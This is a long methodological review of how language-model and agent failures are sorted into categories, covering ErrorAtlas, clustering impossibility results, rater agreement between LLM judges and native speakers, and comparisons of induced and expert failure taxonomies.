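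The 162 conversations that every model failed are mostly the longest ones, and they involve ambiguous requests, formatting rules and instructions that build up over time. A developer can see from this that models tend to fail in long conversations, but a person or a language model has to read the answers to find out whether the models lose track of earlier instructions, misread them or follow some at the expense of others.

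### Having a language model write the categories

Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, used a language model for that job. ErrorMap is their method, and ErrorAtlas is a list of 17 categories they made with it. They collected answers from 83 models on 35 datasets and sampled about 10% of each model's failures on each dataset, for a total of roughly 7,000 wrong answers.

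gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, received each wrong answer along with the question, the reference answer if there was one, and up to three correct answers from other models. It listed what a correct answer needed and checked the wrong answer against each item, quoting the relevant passage. It then wrote a short summary and a title for the first major error, on the assumption that later mistakes often follow from it.

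One problem asked for all positive whole numbers that solve $a^3 + b^3 + c^3 = 2001$. The solutions are 10, 10 and 1 in any order. A Gemini model found all three orders but gave only one in its final answer. It also didn't check whether the largest number could be 9 or less. The error's title, "incomplete solution set", covers both faults. The grouping stage uses only the titles and how often each occurs, so it can't distinguish an incomplete search from an incomplete final answer.

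The grouping itself has four steps:

1. The language model reads a batch of up to 500 titles and writes a first list of categories with descriptions.
2. It reads further batches, rates the current list from 0 to 100 and revises it.
3. It reviews the finished list for vague or contradictory categories.
4. It assigns each title to one category. The process can then start again inside each category to produce subcategories, up to three levels in all.

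Wan, Safavi and colleagues (2024) developed these steps in *TnT-LLM* for sorting large collections of text, such as records of what people ask a chatbot. They wanted to reduce the time and money it takes for experts to write categories by hand. Their method starts by summarising each text. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) describes a version in which an algorithm then clusters the summaries and draws each batch from all the clusters in turn, so that a common topic does not fill a whole batch. The revisions stop when the language model's rating of its own list has not improved for three rounds. AdaMAST applies the same general approach to the traces of AI agents.

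ErrorAtlas has these categories:

| Category | What the model did | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Missing required element | Left out something the question asked for | 15.6% |
| Specification misinterpretation | Misunderstood the task | 11.5% |
| Logical reasoning error | Drew a wrong inference | 9.1% |
| Incorrect identification | Mistook one thing or concept for another | 9.0% |
| Computation error | Calculated wrongly | 8.5% |
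| Output formatting error | Broke a rule about layout or style | 7.7% |
| Irrelevant content | Added unnecessary or unrelated material | 7.1% |
| Factual error | Gave or invented a false fact | 5.7% |
| Incomplete reasoning | Left out steps or justification | 5.0% |
| Counting error | Missed cases or counted them twice | 4.7% |
| Answer selection error | Chose the wrong option | 4.4% |
| Naming or symbol error | Used a wrong name in code or notation | 3.2% |
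| Tool usage error | Called the wrong tool or used it wrongly | 2.8% |
| Unit conversion error | Converted units wrongly | 1.8% |
| Inappropriate refusal | Refused without good reason | 1.4% |
| False positive detection | Reported a mistake that was not there | 1.0% |
| Error detection failure | Missed a mistake that was there | 0.7% |

The answer of 24 for Tracy's wire would probably go under "unit conversion error", which suggests a better fix than "semantic understanding error" does. The list can also show that a benchmark measures something other than its name suggests. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that about 44% of the errors on three benchmarks known for difficult reasoning had little to do with reasoning. Many were calculation errors, miscounts or missing parts of the answer, which clustering by passes and failures could not have shown.

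The shares depend on which datasets are in the sample. Fourteen of the 35 datasets test whether a model can call software functions correctly, so a different collection would probably have fewer tool errors and might have no category for them.

### What the instructions put into the list

The prompt tells the language model to write at most 25 categories, to aim for that number, and to avoid overlap and vague names such as "Other". ErrorAtlas ended up with fewer than 25, so the limit did not determine the exact number, but a limit of 10 would have forced a shorter list.

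Ashury-Tahan and colleagues observed no overlap among the categories and suggest that repeated revision merges similar errors. The ban on overlap at least partly explains this result, but some overlap remains. An answer that omits a step of a proof could count as a missing element or as incomplete reasoning, and people who apply overlapping labels may disagree. One subcategory of "inappropriate refusal" covers the opposite error, failing to refuse a request that the model should have refused.

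Another instruction is to name general skills and ignore subject matter, with "Factual Error" as an example of a good name and "Incorrect Anatomical Knowledge" as a bad one. FailureScope has no such rule, and one of its clusters is about anatomy. A hospital might well prefer the name that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues ruled out, because it would want to know which medical subjects a model gets wrong. The two lists differ here because of a choice the researchers made before either method had sorted any errors.

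### How well ErrorAtlas holds up

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested each stage, mostly with another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, as the judge. The list covered 95.2% of the sampled errors. When shown an individual error with its ErrorAtlas label and another label picked at random from the list, the judge preferred the ErrorAtlas label 92% of the time. But a random alternative is usually easy to reject, such as "unit conversion error" for an error labelled "missing required element". A similar alternative, such as "incomplete reasoning", would make a much better test.

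The judge accepted 89% of the error descriptions behind ErrorAtlas. It was given each description before deciding, so it only had to check whether the description was plausible, and two language models may both accept the same wrong description.

In a more revealing check, the researchers reworded the prompt and had the same errors described again. They read 100 examples and found that 45% of the new titles meant the same as the old ones, 30% differed in how specific they were, and 25% named a different error. Some answers contain several faults, so a different title isn't always wrong. Still, anyone who wants to fix a particular failure should check the diagnosis, because rewording the prompt can change it.

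The categories were more stable than the individual titles. When the researchers rebuilt the list with a reworded prompt and a sample of 15% of the failures, they found counterparts for 15 of the 17 categories. With a smaller language model and a 5% sample, they found counterparts for nine. The missing categories included "factual error" and "counting error", which are not especially rare.

The researchers matched the lists by hand and accepted loose matches. For example, they paired "naming or symbol error" with "data retrieval or lookup error", and "unit conversion error" with "incorrect data handling". A developer would probably respond differently to the two names in each pair. These results suggest that the method reliably finds a few broad types of error, such as faulty logic and miscalculation, but is less reliable for the rest.

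ErrorMap also produced five categories for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU whose makers had already sorted GPT-4o's errors by hand. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report similar shares of errors for the two sets of categories. This is encouraging, but similar shares don't show that the same errors were placed in matching categories.

In *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) independently tested TnT-LLM on software engineering records, such as source code and bug reports. They compared its output with eight taxonomies that researchers had written by hand. They also tested CLIMB, which clusters the records first and then has language models name the clusters and arrange them in levels.

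Language-model judges rated TnT-LLM's taxonomies about as highly as those made by people, though TnT-LLM tended to make them too complex. CLIMB was 8 to 49 times cheaper, but it usually scored lower when the right category depended on technical understanding and not just similar wording. The strongest argument for either method is the time it saves. Nakashima and colleagues cite a team that spent 328 person-hours on two taxonomies of 687 cases, while the automated methods took minutes to hours.

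### Why data cannot settle the grouping

More data can make categories steadier, but it can't determine which similarities should count. Satosi Watanabe proved a version of this in 1969 with the ugly duckling theorem, which takes its name from Hans Christian Andersen's story. Suppose an evaluator has three responses to sort:

- A treats feet as inches in the question about Tracy's wire.
- B treats hours as minutes in a question about a train.
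- C refuses to answer the question about the wire.

Most people would put A and B together. But any property divides the responses into those that have it and those that don't, and three responses can form eight different sets:

| Responses with the property | Example of such a property |
|---|---|
| None | Earns full marks |
| A | Treats feet as inches |
| B | Treats hours as minutes |
| C | Is a refusal |
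| A and B | Ignores a difference in units |
| A and C | Responds to a question about wire |
| B and C | Does not contain the number 24 |
| A, B and C | Earns no marks |

Any two of A, B and C appear together in two of the eight sets, so every pair is equally similar. With $n$ responses there are $2^n$ sets, and each pair appears together in $2^{n-2}$ of them, or a quarter. The same would be true of the 7,000 errors behind ErrorAtlas.

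The theorem depends on counting every possible property and weighting them all equally, which nobody does in practice. A and B seem alike because most people give more weight to ignoring units than to not containing the number 24. That judgement has to come from outside the list of properties. *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) attributes this kind of relativity to logic and language, which fits the fact that collecting more cases does not remove it.

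FailureScope gives its 18 models equal weight, so the twelve older ones together have twice the influence of the other six. ErrorMap gives weight to skills and almost none to subjects. Either choice can be reasonable, depending on the purpose. A developer who plans to improve unit conversion has good reason to group A and B, while someone investigating why a model refuses questions about wire would compare A with C.

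Even after an evaluator has settled how to measure similarity, there is a further problem in turning distances into groups. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no clustering method can meet three simple conditions at once:

- Scale invariance: multiplying all the distances by the same number leaves the clusters unchanged, just as switching from miles to kilometres should not change a grouping of towns.
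- Richness: the method can produce any possible grouping, given suitable distances.
- Consistency: the clusters stay the same if items in the same cluster move closer together and items in different clusters move further apart.

Three errors, A, B and C, are enough to show why they conflict. By richness, some set of distances must lead the method to put each error in its own cluster. Suppose this happens when A and B are 3 apart, A and C are 4 apart, and B and C are 5 apart. By consistency, the method must also keep the errors separate whenever each of these distances stays the same or grows, because errors in different clusters have only moved further apart.

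Now suppose that A and B are 0.1 apart and both are 2 away from C. Multiplying these distances by 50 gives 5, 100 and 100. These are all at least as large as the original distances, so the method must keep the three errors separate. By scale invariance, it must also keep them separate at distances of 0.1, 2 and 2, even though almost anyone would group A with B. The same argument works for any distances greater than zero, so the method can never group anything, which violates the richness condition.

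Practical methods therefore violate at least one condition. A method that always produces ten clusters violates richness, and one that joins any two errors less than a fixed distance apart violates scale invariance. FailureScope requires at least ten tasks in a cluster, which also violates richness because a distinctive failure that affects only nine tasks can't have its own category. ErrorMap doesn't calculate distances, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly, but its limit of 25 categories similarly rules out some groupings.

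Consistency is the easiest of the three conditions to question. Suppose a cluster of unit errors shrinks into two compact groups, one for lengths and one for times. Every distance within the original cluster is now smaller, so consistency requires the method to keep the cluster whole, but an evaluator might reasonably want to split it. Later researchers have found that some common methods can satisfy modified versions of the conditions, but someone still has to decide which version suits the errors at hand and needs more than the distances to do so.

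## Do different raters put the same failure in the same category?

Evaluators often compare models by the percentage of each model's errors that fall into a given category, such as missing steps. The comparison is sound only if another rater, human or machine, would sort the same failures in much the same way. Beesetty (2026) attempted such a comparison in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, but ended up explaining why the results could not be trusted.

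The study concerns "compositional collapse", in which a model notices a detail that the problem requires and later drops or misuses it. Twelve models solved translated school word problems, based on GSM8K, in eleven languages. This produced 2,316 usable records, including 1,546 wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, judged every record after seeing the question, the reference answer and the model's output. It decided whether the answer was right, then looked for evidence of three failures, quoting a passage for each or writing "none":

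- Compositional collapse.
- Reasoning drift, in which the early steps are correct and a later error spoils the rest.
- Format instability, in which the output breaks a required layout.

A program tested each wrong answer for three kinds of failure in a fixed order, starting with collapse, and labeled it with the first that matched. Answers that matched none went into a fourth category, "mismodeling". By this count, collapse was the most common failure in all twelve models.

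### One label for failures that fit two

Suppose a cyclist rides at 10 kilometres an hour for two hours and then at 15 for one more. A model states that the speed changes and correctly calculates 20 kilometres for the first two hours, but then adds 10 for the third and answers 30 instead of 35. The error counts as collapse because the model stated the change of speed and then didn't use it. It also counts as drift because the early steps are right and a later one is wrong. Collapse describes what the model lost and drift describes when the error occurred, so in Nickerson and colleagues' terms they belong to separate dimensions.

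Beesetty found evidence for more than one category in 775 of the 1,546 failures, or 50.1%, and in 761 of those the two categories were collapse and drift. Ten invented failures in roughly the study's proportions show what the order of the tests then does:

| Number of failures | Evidence of collapse | Evidence of drift | Label if collapse comes first | Label if drift comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
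| 3 | Yes | No | Collapse | Collapse |
| 1 | No | Yes | Drift | Drift |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Collapse | Drift |
| 1 | No | No | Mismodeling | Mismodeling |
| **Total: 10** | **8** | **6** | **8 collapse, 1 drift, 1 mismodeling** | **3 collapse, 6 drift, 1 mismodeling** |

The evidence is the same in both cases, but collapse falls from eight failures to three. The three tests can run in six orders. Across these orders in the real data, collapse's share of the failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%, and drift's from 14.9% to 64.7%. Testing for drift first made it the most common failure in eleven of the twelve models.

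The order can also change which model appears more prone to collapse, because the two categories overlap much more for some models than for others. With collapse first, collapse accounts for 90.2% of the failures of Neural-Chat-7B, the least accurate model, and 62.5% of those of Claude Sonnet 5. With drift first, collapse's share is at most 26.1% for Neural-Chat-7B and 51.6% for Claude Sonnet 5.

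Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose most common failure stayed the same, and only 10.9% of its failures had evidence for several categories, compared with at least 30.5% for every other model. Its errors may be easier to classify, but it was also the judge and may have treated its own answers differently. The study can't separate these explanations. Weak models had the most overlap, but even without the four models that got fewer than 10% of the answers right, 38.7% of failures fitted more than one category.

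### One fault, two labels

Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, had the same problem with three models built for Polish. The tasks, in Polish, required the models to call weather tools and use the results. Prejzner tested six compressed versions of each model, which store its numbers in fewer bits, from 8 down to 2. A program classified failures as protocol errors, arithmetic errors or problems with the sequence of tool calls, again stopping at the first rule that matched.

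On one set of arithmetic tasks with 2-bit compression, 35 of 46 failures by the 11-billion-parameter Bielik model fitted several classes, as did 30 of 46 by the 7-billion-parameter Bielik. Heavy compression was not the only cause, since the smaller Bielik failed 21 times at 8 bits on another set of tasks, and only one of those failures fitted a single class. For the third model, PLLuM, reversing the order of the rules would relabel 101 of 140 failures.

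Much of the smaller Bielik's overlap at 8 bits comes from one recurring mistake. After two correct tool calls, it often wrote the name of the third tool in the field meant for the type of action. The software rejected the call, which counted as a protocol error. Because the tool never ran, a required call was missing, which counted as a tool error. A developer needs to fix only the malformed call. When a repair program rewrote such calls, five of six failures on one group of tasks became successes.

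One failure can therefore have several labels without involving several faults. For the 2-bit models, Prejzner compared the length of failed runs, which requires no categories, instead of relying on the labels. The larger Bielik's median failed run took one step and about 1,500 tokens, while the smaller one's took four steps and about 9,100 tokens. More than half of the larger model's failures were immediate answers without a tool call, usually with an invented temperature, forecast or alert.

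### Native speakers against the judge

The order of the tests can be corrected afterwards, provided the judge found the right evidence. To check whether it had, Beesetty asked native speakers, one for each of the eleven languages, to review 179 of the records. The reviewers saw the question, the reference answer and the model's output, but not the category name or the judge's verdict. They first decided whether the model's answer was right. If it was wrong, they said whether the model had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it.

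On whether the answer was right, the reviewers and the judge agreed almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.932. The four disagreements all involved transcripts that had been cut short. On collapse, kappa was 0.093 for the 142 answers that the reviewers considered wrong:

| | Reviewer: collapse | Reviewer: not collapse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: collapse | 38 | 56 | 94 |
| Judge: not collapse | 14 | 34 | 48 |
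| Total | 52 | 90 | 142 |

The reviewers agreed on 72 of the 142 answers, or 50.7%, when chance alone would give 45.7%. Their high agreement on correctness shows that they could read the transcripts and were judging the same answers.

The low kappa could mean that "noticed and then dropped" is too vague to apply consistently, that Claude Sonnet 5 is bad at this task, or that its instructions were misleading. Ratings from one reviewer per answer can't separate these explanations, so Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language rate the same 142 answers without seeing the earlier verdicts. The second reviewers marked 21 answers as unclear. On the other 121, the two rounds of human ratings agreed with a kappa of 0.659, while neither round's kappa with the judge exceeded 0.094. People could apply the category fairly consistently, so vagueness was not the main problem.

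Beesetty then gave Claude Sonnet 5 the reviewers' instructions word for word and had it rate the same answers again. On the 106 answers that it and both human rounds could classify, its agreement with the second human round rose from 0.147 to 0.636, close to the agreement between the two groups of people. It also found collapse about as often as they did. Agreement between the model's new and earlier ratings was only 0.197.

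Since the model and the answers stayed the same, the change must have come from the instructions. A model incapable of the task would have done badly with either set. The original instructions differed from the reviewers' in four main ways:

- They defined collapse as dropping a detail that the model had "noticed or invented", whereas the reviewers' definition covered only noticing.
- They asked for evidence of every failure in every transcript, which may encourage a judge to find some. The reviewers answered one yes-or-no question about answers they had already judged wrong.
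- They gave no example of collapse.
- They told the judge to compare the output with the reference answer.

The experiment changed all four together, so it can't show which mattered most. Both groups of reviewers and the rerun judge saw the same example, a simple case in which a model calculates a quantity and leaves it out of the last step. They may have agreed partly because the example led them to the same narrow reading. The result supports the definition only when paired with this example, and another example might give a different kappa.

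Using a second language model as a check would have hidden much of the problem. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, working from the original instructions, agreed with the judge at 0.348 on collapse, which is still low but far higher than the reviewers' 0.093. It agreed with the reviewers no better than the judge did.

### A phrase missing from the translation

The judge found collapse 1.81 times as often as the first group of reviewers. When Beesetty looked at the languages separately, much of the gap came from two problems about puppies, so a bias towards finding collapse may not explain all of it. In the English version of one problem, each of Ibrahim's dogs has "13 puppies with spots", so all 702 of his puppies count as spotted and the answer is 801 out of 900, or 89%. The Bengali and Chinese versions leave out "with spots", which makes the answer 99 out of 900, or 11%.

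All twelve models scored zero on these two problems in Bengali and Chinese, and the usual Bengali answer was 11%, which the text supports. The judge compared these answers with the reference answer and recorded collapse in 27 of 32 cases, which would mean the models had registered the spotted puppies and then lost track of them. One group of reviewers recorded collapse in four cases and the other in eight. One reviewer, who wasn't asked about the translation, explained that the model had counted no spots on Ibrahim's puppies because the question didn't mention any.

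Outside the round containing these problems, the judge found collapse only 1.17 times as often as the reviewers did. Kappa there was still just 0.180, so the missing phrase explains much of the difference in totals but little of the disagreement over individual answers.

Comparing the numbers in each translation with those in the original is an easy way to find some of these defects. This check found a Chinese problem about empty flats that was missing a figure, which changed the answer from 40 to 500. It could not find the error in the puppies problem because the translation kept every number.

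The exact figures may not apply to other evaluations. The 2,316 records all come from school mathematics and use only eight problem structures with different numbers. The models are a convenience sample, so the differences between them can't be attributed to size or training, and the answers that people reviewed over-represent those the judge had flagged. Each language had one reviewer per round, and Beesetty reviewed the Telugu answers in the first round. Two raters can disagree about individual failures and still reach similar totals, and 179 records are too few to test whether rankings of models would change. The order effect is more likely to apply elsewhere, because it follows from arithmetic wherever categories overlap and a fixed rule picks one.

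### Agreement on real incidents

Raters who work from news reports have less information than those with a full transcript. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed or could have harmed children. Two team members labelled incidents independently, then settled their disagreements. Before those discussions, they measured agreement on a random 150 incidents using Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, and found 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode. By convention, researchers draw firm conclusions only above 0.80 and tentative ones from 0.67, so Jiao and colleagues treat their findings about failure modes as provisional.

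The raters had most trouble separating "contextual norm violation" (using AI in a way that breaks the expectations of a setting, such as a school) from "governance noncompliance", and improper use from malicious use. The first pair accounts for 625 incidents, or 47% of the total. The categories in each pair belong to the same broader family, deployment problems for the first pair and misuse for the second, so the family totals are probably more trustworthy than those for the individual failure modes.

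More concrete definitions can bring much higher agreement. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two people sorted 30 mistakes language models made when judging phone-operating agents. They reached a kappa of 0.957, which the paper attributes to defining the seven categories by observable behaviour. The sample is small, but the explanation is plausible because raters can see a behaviour in a transcript but must infer a motive or a breach of norms.

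### Remedies

The simplest remedy for overlapping categories is to record every label that fits and report the overlap. The multilingual study could then report about 26% collapse alone, 15% drift alone, 50% more than one category and 8.5% none of the three. Readers would be less likely to conclude that one failure dominates. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) allowed up to five labels for each description of how people responded to an AI incident, and its 6,893 descriptions received an average of 3.5. The share of labels in each category changed by only 1–3% when the prompt was reworded. This is encouraging, but the shares could stay stable even if individual descriptions received different labels.

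A drawback of recording several labels is that a single fault, such as the malformed tool call, is counted twice. Someone who has to send each failure to one engineering team also still needs a main label. Choosing the earliest fault in the chain as that label would be easier to justify than applying tests in an arbitrary order.

When a program picks the label, evaluators should run it with the categories in every order of preference and publish the range of results. This takes little work if they have kept the original evidence. They can't do this when a person reads a report and writes down one main cause, as in the study of incidents involving children, because the rater's order of preference is unstated. Asking the rater for a second choice would reveal some of the overlap between categories.

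Evaluators also need a shared sample that at least two people and every judge model rate separately, using the same written instructions. With only one person, low agreement doesn't show whether the person, the judge or the definition is at fault. The sample should include the cases where models do worst. When Beesetty had results from only six languages, which happened to be the ones in which the models did best, the judge found collapse in 62.1% of failures and the reviewers found it in 58.6%, so the judge seemed unbiased.

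Trial runs can improve the instructions for labelling failures. For *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), two raters labelled about a fifth of 156 service failures, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the rules. A later check on 31 incidents gave a kappa of 0.89. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), a language model identified which work tasks were involved in each incident. Adding one requirement to its prompt raised its agreement with people from 0.76 to 0.97. The 0.97 was measured on the same 100 incidents that had shown the requirement was needed, so agreement may be lower on new ones. Evaluators can avoid this problem by keeping some cases back for a final test.

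*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) concludes that better definitions, examples and procedures can reduce the variation between annotators but not remove it.

### Why reliable labels can still be wrong

Agreement shows that raters are applying the same rule, but the rule may be a poor one. Prejzner's program always gives the same failure the same label, yet most of its labels for PLLuM would change if someone reversed two arbitrary priorities.

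People can also share a convention. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), two annotators sorted 20 incidents into six classes and agreed on all of them (kappa = 1.00). In two of the incidents, a model had invented legal advice or citations, and both annotators classified these by their legal consequences rather than their cause. The paper presents the result as strong evidence that its classes are unambiguous, but an engineer who used them to count invented facts would miss both cases.

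Adding more raters doesn't solve this if they make the same mistakes. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, had three language models vote to assign each of 6,639 incidents to one of 20 security risks, then checked a sample by hand. The labels were right 93% of the time for the best categories and 13% for the worst, "vector and embedding weaknesses". That category covers attacks on the databases of text that some AI systems search, but the models often used it for incidents in which someone had tampered with a system's data, which belong in a neighbouring category.

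Even careful raters with a full transcript can judge only what the model wrote. Two raters may agree that the model mentioned a detail and later left it out, but a model's written reasoning does not always match the computation that produced its answer. Their agreement is therefore better evidence of what the text contains than of why the model failed.

A correctly applied label can also lead people to fix the wrong thing. An AI system at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues record only the failure mode most directly involved in each incident, so they labelled this one a reliability failure in the model. They also note that the model's error was ordinary and that the harm was so serious because nobody had to confirm the alert before armed police responded. Two raters who followed the rule would agree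 on the label, but a school that acted on it might replace the detector and still not require anyone to confirm its alerts.

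## Expert and induced failure categories tested on the same AI systems

An induced taxonomy is a data-derived taxonomy that a language model writes from examples of errors or traces. Raters can apply either an induced or an expert taxonomy consistently, so their agreement can't show which is better. Several research teams have tried both kinds on the same systems. Their tests address whether induced categories match what experts see, whether they help anyone repair a system, and whether evaluators can use them to compare systems. These three questions may have different answers.

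### How AdaMAST writes a list for one system

Cemri and colleagues ran the largest set of comparisons. After making MAST, their expert list of 14 failure modes, they built AdaMAST, a program that reads the traces of one AI system and writes a list of failure codes for it. They fixed three groups of codes, which they call axes, according to where a developer would make the repair:

- System codes cover faults in the software that runs the agents, such as ending a task too early.
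- Role codes cover one agent's job. In "coordinator aggregation mismatch", for example, the agent that combines results passes on conflicting answers.
- Domain codes cover missing knowledge of the subject, such as "physical law violation" in science questions.

The language model writes the codes within each axis in four stages:

1. It reads a sample of traces and describes the subject, the agents' roles and the common errors. An ordinary program also flags loops, refusals, tool errors and answers that were cut short.
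2. It proposes codes for each axis separately, with a definition and the evidence to look for.
3. It merges duplicates, moves misplaced codes and looks for gaps.
4. Four language models use the draft to label five traces held back for this purpose. The draft passes if the average Cohen's kappa between pairs of models reaches 0.75 and coverage reaches 0.70. Otherwise AdaMAST merges, adds or relabels codes and tries again, for up to five rounds.

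AdaMAST has no target number of codes. Across 203 runs, the median list length fell from 24 codes to 20, and the final lists had between 6 and 54. In a system without distinct roles, the role codes cover phases of work, such as planning and checking, or there are none.

For the system and domain axes, the language model starts from general knowledge rather than the traces. It suggests likely failures, then keeps those it finds evidence for. Its general knowledge presumably includes published lists of failures, perhaps even MAST.

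The kappa requirement is also easier to meet than it sounds, because the four models discuss their labels before settling them and the 0.75 threshold applies to broad areas of failure, not individual codes. Cemri and colleagues accept that meeting it shows only that models can apply the codes consistently, so they asked human experts to check whether the codes are right.

### Agreement with experts

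The experts' labels came from TRAIL, a collection of 117 traces of agents answering questions from GAIA. GAIA is a benchmark that requires web searches and other tools. Four software engineers had labelled the traces using 20 hand-written categories. AdaMAST produced 29 codes for the same traces without access to the engineers' labels. Four language models then labelled the traces with each list, following the same instructions. To make the lists comparable, Cemri and colleagues grouped all the labels into three areas: reasoning, planning and system.

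The models' labels agreed with the experts' at a kappa of 0.682 with the induced codes and 0.516 with TRAIL's own categories. This is surprising because the experts had used TRAIL's categories. The induced codes may be easier for a model to recognise because they are more specific. Six of them correspond to TRAIL's single category of "incorrect problem identification", including one for filtering or totalling a table wrongly.

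The 0.682 depends on a lenient rule, under which a label counts if any one of the four models chose it:

| Models that must choose a label | Kappa with experts | Kappa when models also cite evidence and discuss |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 4 | 0.682 | 0.761 |
| At least 2 of 4 | 0.500 | 0.725 |
| At least 3 of 4 | 0.307 | 0.645 |

Both columns use the induced codes. TRAIL's categories have only one figure, 0.516, so the induced codes might not keep their lead under a stricter rule. The lenient rule may also favor a list of 29 codes over a list of 20, because the longer list gives the models more chances to mark each area.

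Agreement on the specific failure was much lower, with a kappa of about 0.34 when Cemri and colleagues translated the induced codes into TRAIL's 20 categories. For example, an expert might label a failure as the agent misreading a tool's output, while a model labels it as the agent misunderstanding the problem. Both labels identify a reasoning failure, but a developer would need to know which one was right.

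In *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared the categories themselves. Their program, AutoTraceGT, automates grounded theory, the method used to develop MAST, by dividing coding, grouping and merging among several AI agents. It treats the list of categories as saturated when two rounds in a row add few new ones.

They ran it on traces for which Kunlun Zhu and other researchers had already published expert categories and explanations of each failure. The traces came from the benchmarks ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), GAIA and WebShop (online shopping).

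| | ALFWorld | GAIA | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert categories | 15 | 11 | 10 |
| Induced categories | 20 | 17 | 13 |
| Expert categories that the induced list covered | 75.0% | 73.7% | 90.9% |
| Induced categories with an expert counterpart | 60.0% | 63.2% | 88.9% |
| Experts' explanations that the induced list covered | 82.4% | 58.0% | 87.9% |

The percentages are approximate at best. They can't be simple shares of the categories listed, since 75% of 15 is 11.25. Lu and colleagues also used GPT-5 to judge what counted as covered, and the induced categories came from GPT-5-mini, a smaller related model. They acknowledge that the results depend on this judge.

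On these figures, the induced list missed between about a tenth and a quarter of the expert categories. Lu and colleagues give three examples of failures that the experts' list did not separate:

- In ALFWorld, an agent takes no action when it needs to take one. The experts had categories for invalid and impossible actions, but both assume that the agent tried something.
- In GAIA, an agent announces a change of plan and never carries it out. The experts had divided failures among five parts of an agent's operation, and this failure crosses the boundary between planning and execution.
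- In WebShop, an agent switches back and forth between turning pages and starting again, without learning from the results. The experts' label was "inefficient plan", which also covered other kinds of wasted effort.

These distinctions are useful, but they don't show that experts can't make them. The human-written taxonomy MAST already has a category for actions that don't match the stated reasoning. The unfulfilled change of plan in the WebShop example would fit there, as a finer division of that category.

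*Enhancing Robot Safety via MLLM-Based Semantic Interpretation of Failure Data* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) makes a similar comparison for robots. A language model that accepts images suggests a cause for each failure based on the moments before it. A second model groups the suggested causes into categories several times, using different prompts, and a further step merges the resulting lists. The paper tests this method on RoboFail, a set of failed object-handling tasks for which experts had defined eight failure modes.

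A language model rated how similar each discovered category $i$ was to each expert category $j$, giving a score $S_{ij}$ from 0 to 1. With $L$ discovered categories and $N$ expert ones, Gupta and colleagues then calculated:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\max_j S_{ij} \qquad\qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max_i S_{ij}$$

Precision is low if the method produces categories that experts don't have, and coverage is low if it misses categories that they do have. The merged list scored 0.920 for precision and 1.000 for coverage, with a harmonic mean of 0.958. By this measure, it covered all eight expert modes, but at least one of its categories had no exact expert equivalent. Single runs averaged 0.818 for precision and 0.900 for coverage, so merging several lists filled gaps in individual runs.

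BERTopic, a program that groups texts by their wording, scored 0.785 and 0.625 on the same failures. When a language model named BERTopic's groups, both figures rose to 0.875, but the groups still combined misordered actions with missing steps and wrong actions.

The formulas do not penalize redundant categories. If a method split "missing step" into five nearly identical categories, each would match the expert category closely and neither score would fall. Gupta and colleagues therefore also tested whether individual failures could be assigned to the categories. Their method achieved an F1 score of 0.855, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.324 for assigning each explanation to the category with the most similar text. The categories were distinct enough to use, but the researchers acknowledge that a language model could still give a plausible but wrong account of why a robot failed.

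### Usefulness for repair

A taxonomy's categories can match an expert's without helping anyone fix a system. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that developers build a taxonomy from their own traces, but rates the evidence for its procedure as limited because it includes no controlled test of whether the procedure improves agents. The book also describes a taxonomy whose early version left out the failures that dominated the project's traces, although public taxonomies covered related ones.

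Cemri and colleagues ran more controlled tests. They kept the rest of each procedure the same and changed the feedback:

| Test | Without a taxonomy | With MAST | With induced codes | Lead of induced codes over MAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redesigning a system for OlympiadBench | 87.9% | 89.5% | 91.9% | 16 of 655 problems |
| SWE-agent fixing software | 60% | 68% | 70% | 1 of 50 tasks |
| Claude Code fixing software | 64.0% | 67.3% | 70.7% | 5 of 150 runs |
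| Choosing among Terminus 2's attempts | 71.2% | 68.5% | 73.0% | 4 tasks |
| Choosing among Claude Code's attempts | 61.2% | 69.0% | 72.4% | 3 tasks |
| Choosing among ForgeCode's attempts | 86.5% | 88.8% | 89.9% | 1 task |

The induced codes came first in every row, but mostly by small margins, and the details of each test further weaken the case for them.

OlympiadBench consists of difficult mathematics and science problems. In this test, a search program repeatedly rewrote the code of a system of agents, kept the versions that did well, and used feedback on failed attempts to guide the next change. At one stage, the feedback included "coordinator aggregation mismatch" because different branches of the system had given different final answers. The program then changed the verifier so that it added to an answer's score instead of accepting or rejecting the answer outright.

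The lead of 16 problems is the largest in the table, but it comes from one search with each kind of feedback, and results can vary by chance between searches. When Cemri and colleagues repeated the free-text search four times on TheoremQA, a mathematics benchmark, the results had a standard deviation of 6.1 percentage points, although part of that came from testing on only 30 problems. On OlympiadBench, the free-text search also ended after 26 rounds, while the search with induced codes ran for 97, even though both had the same budget. This difference makes it harder to credit the result to the codes alone.

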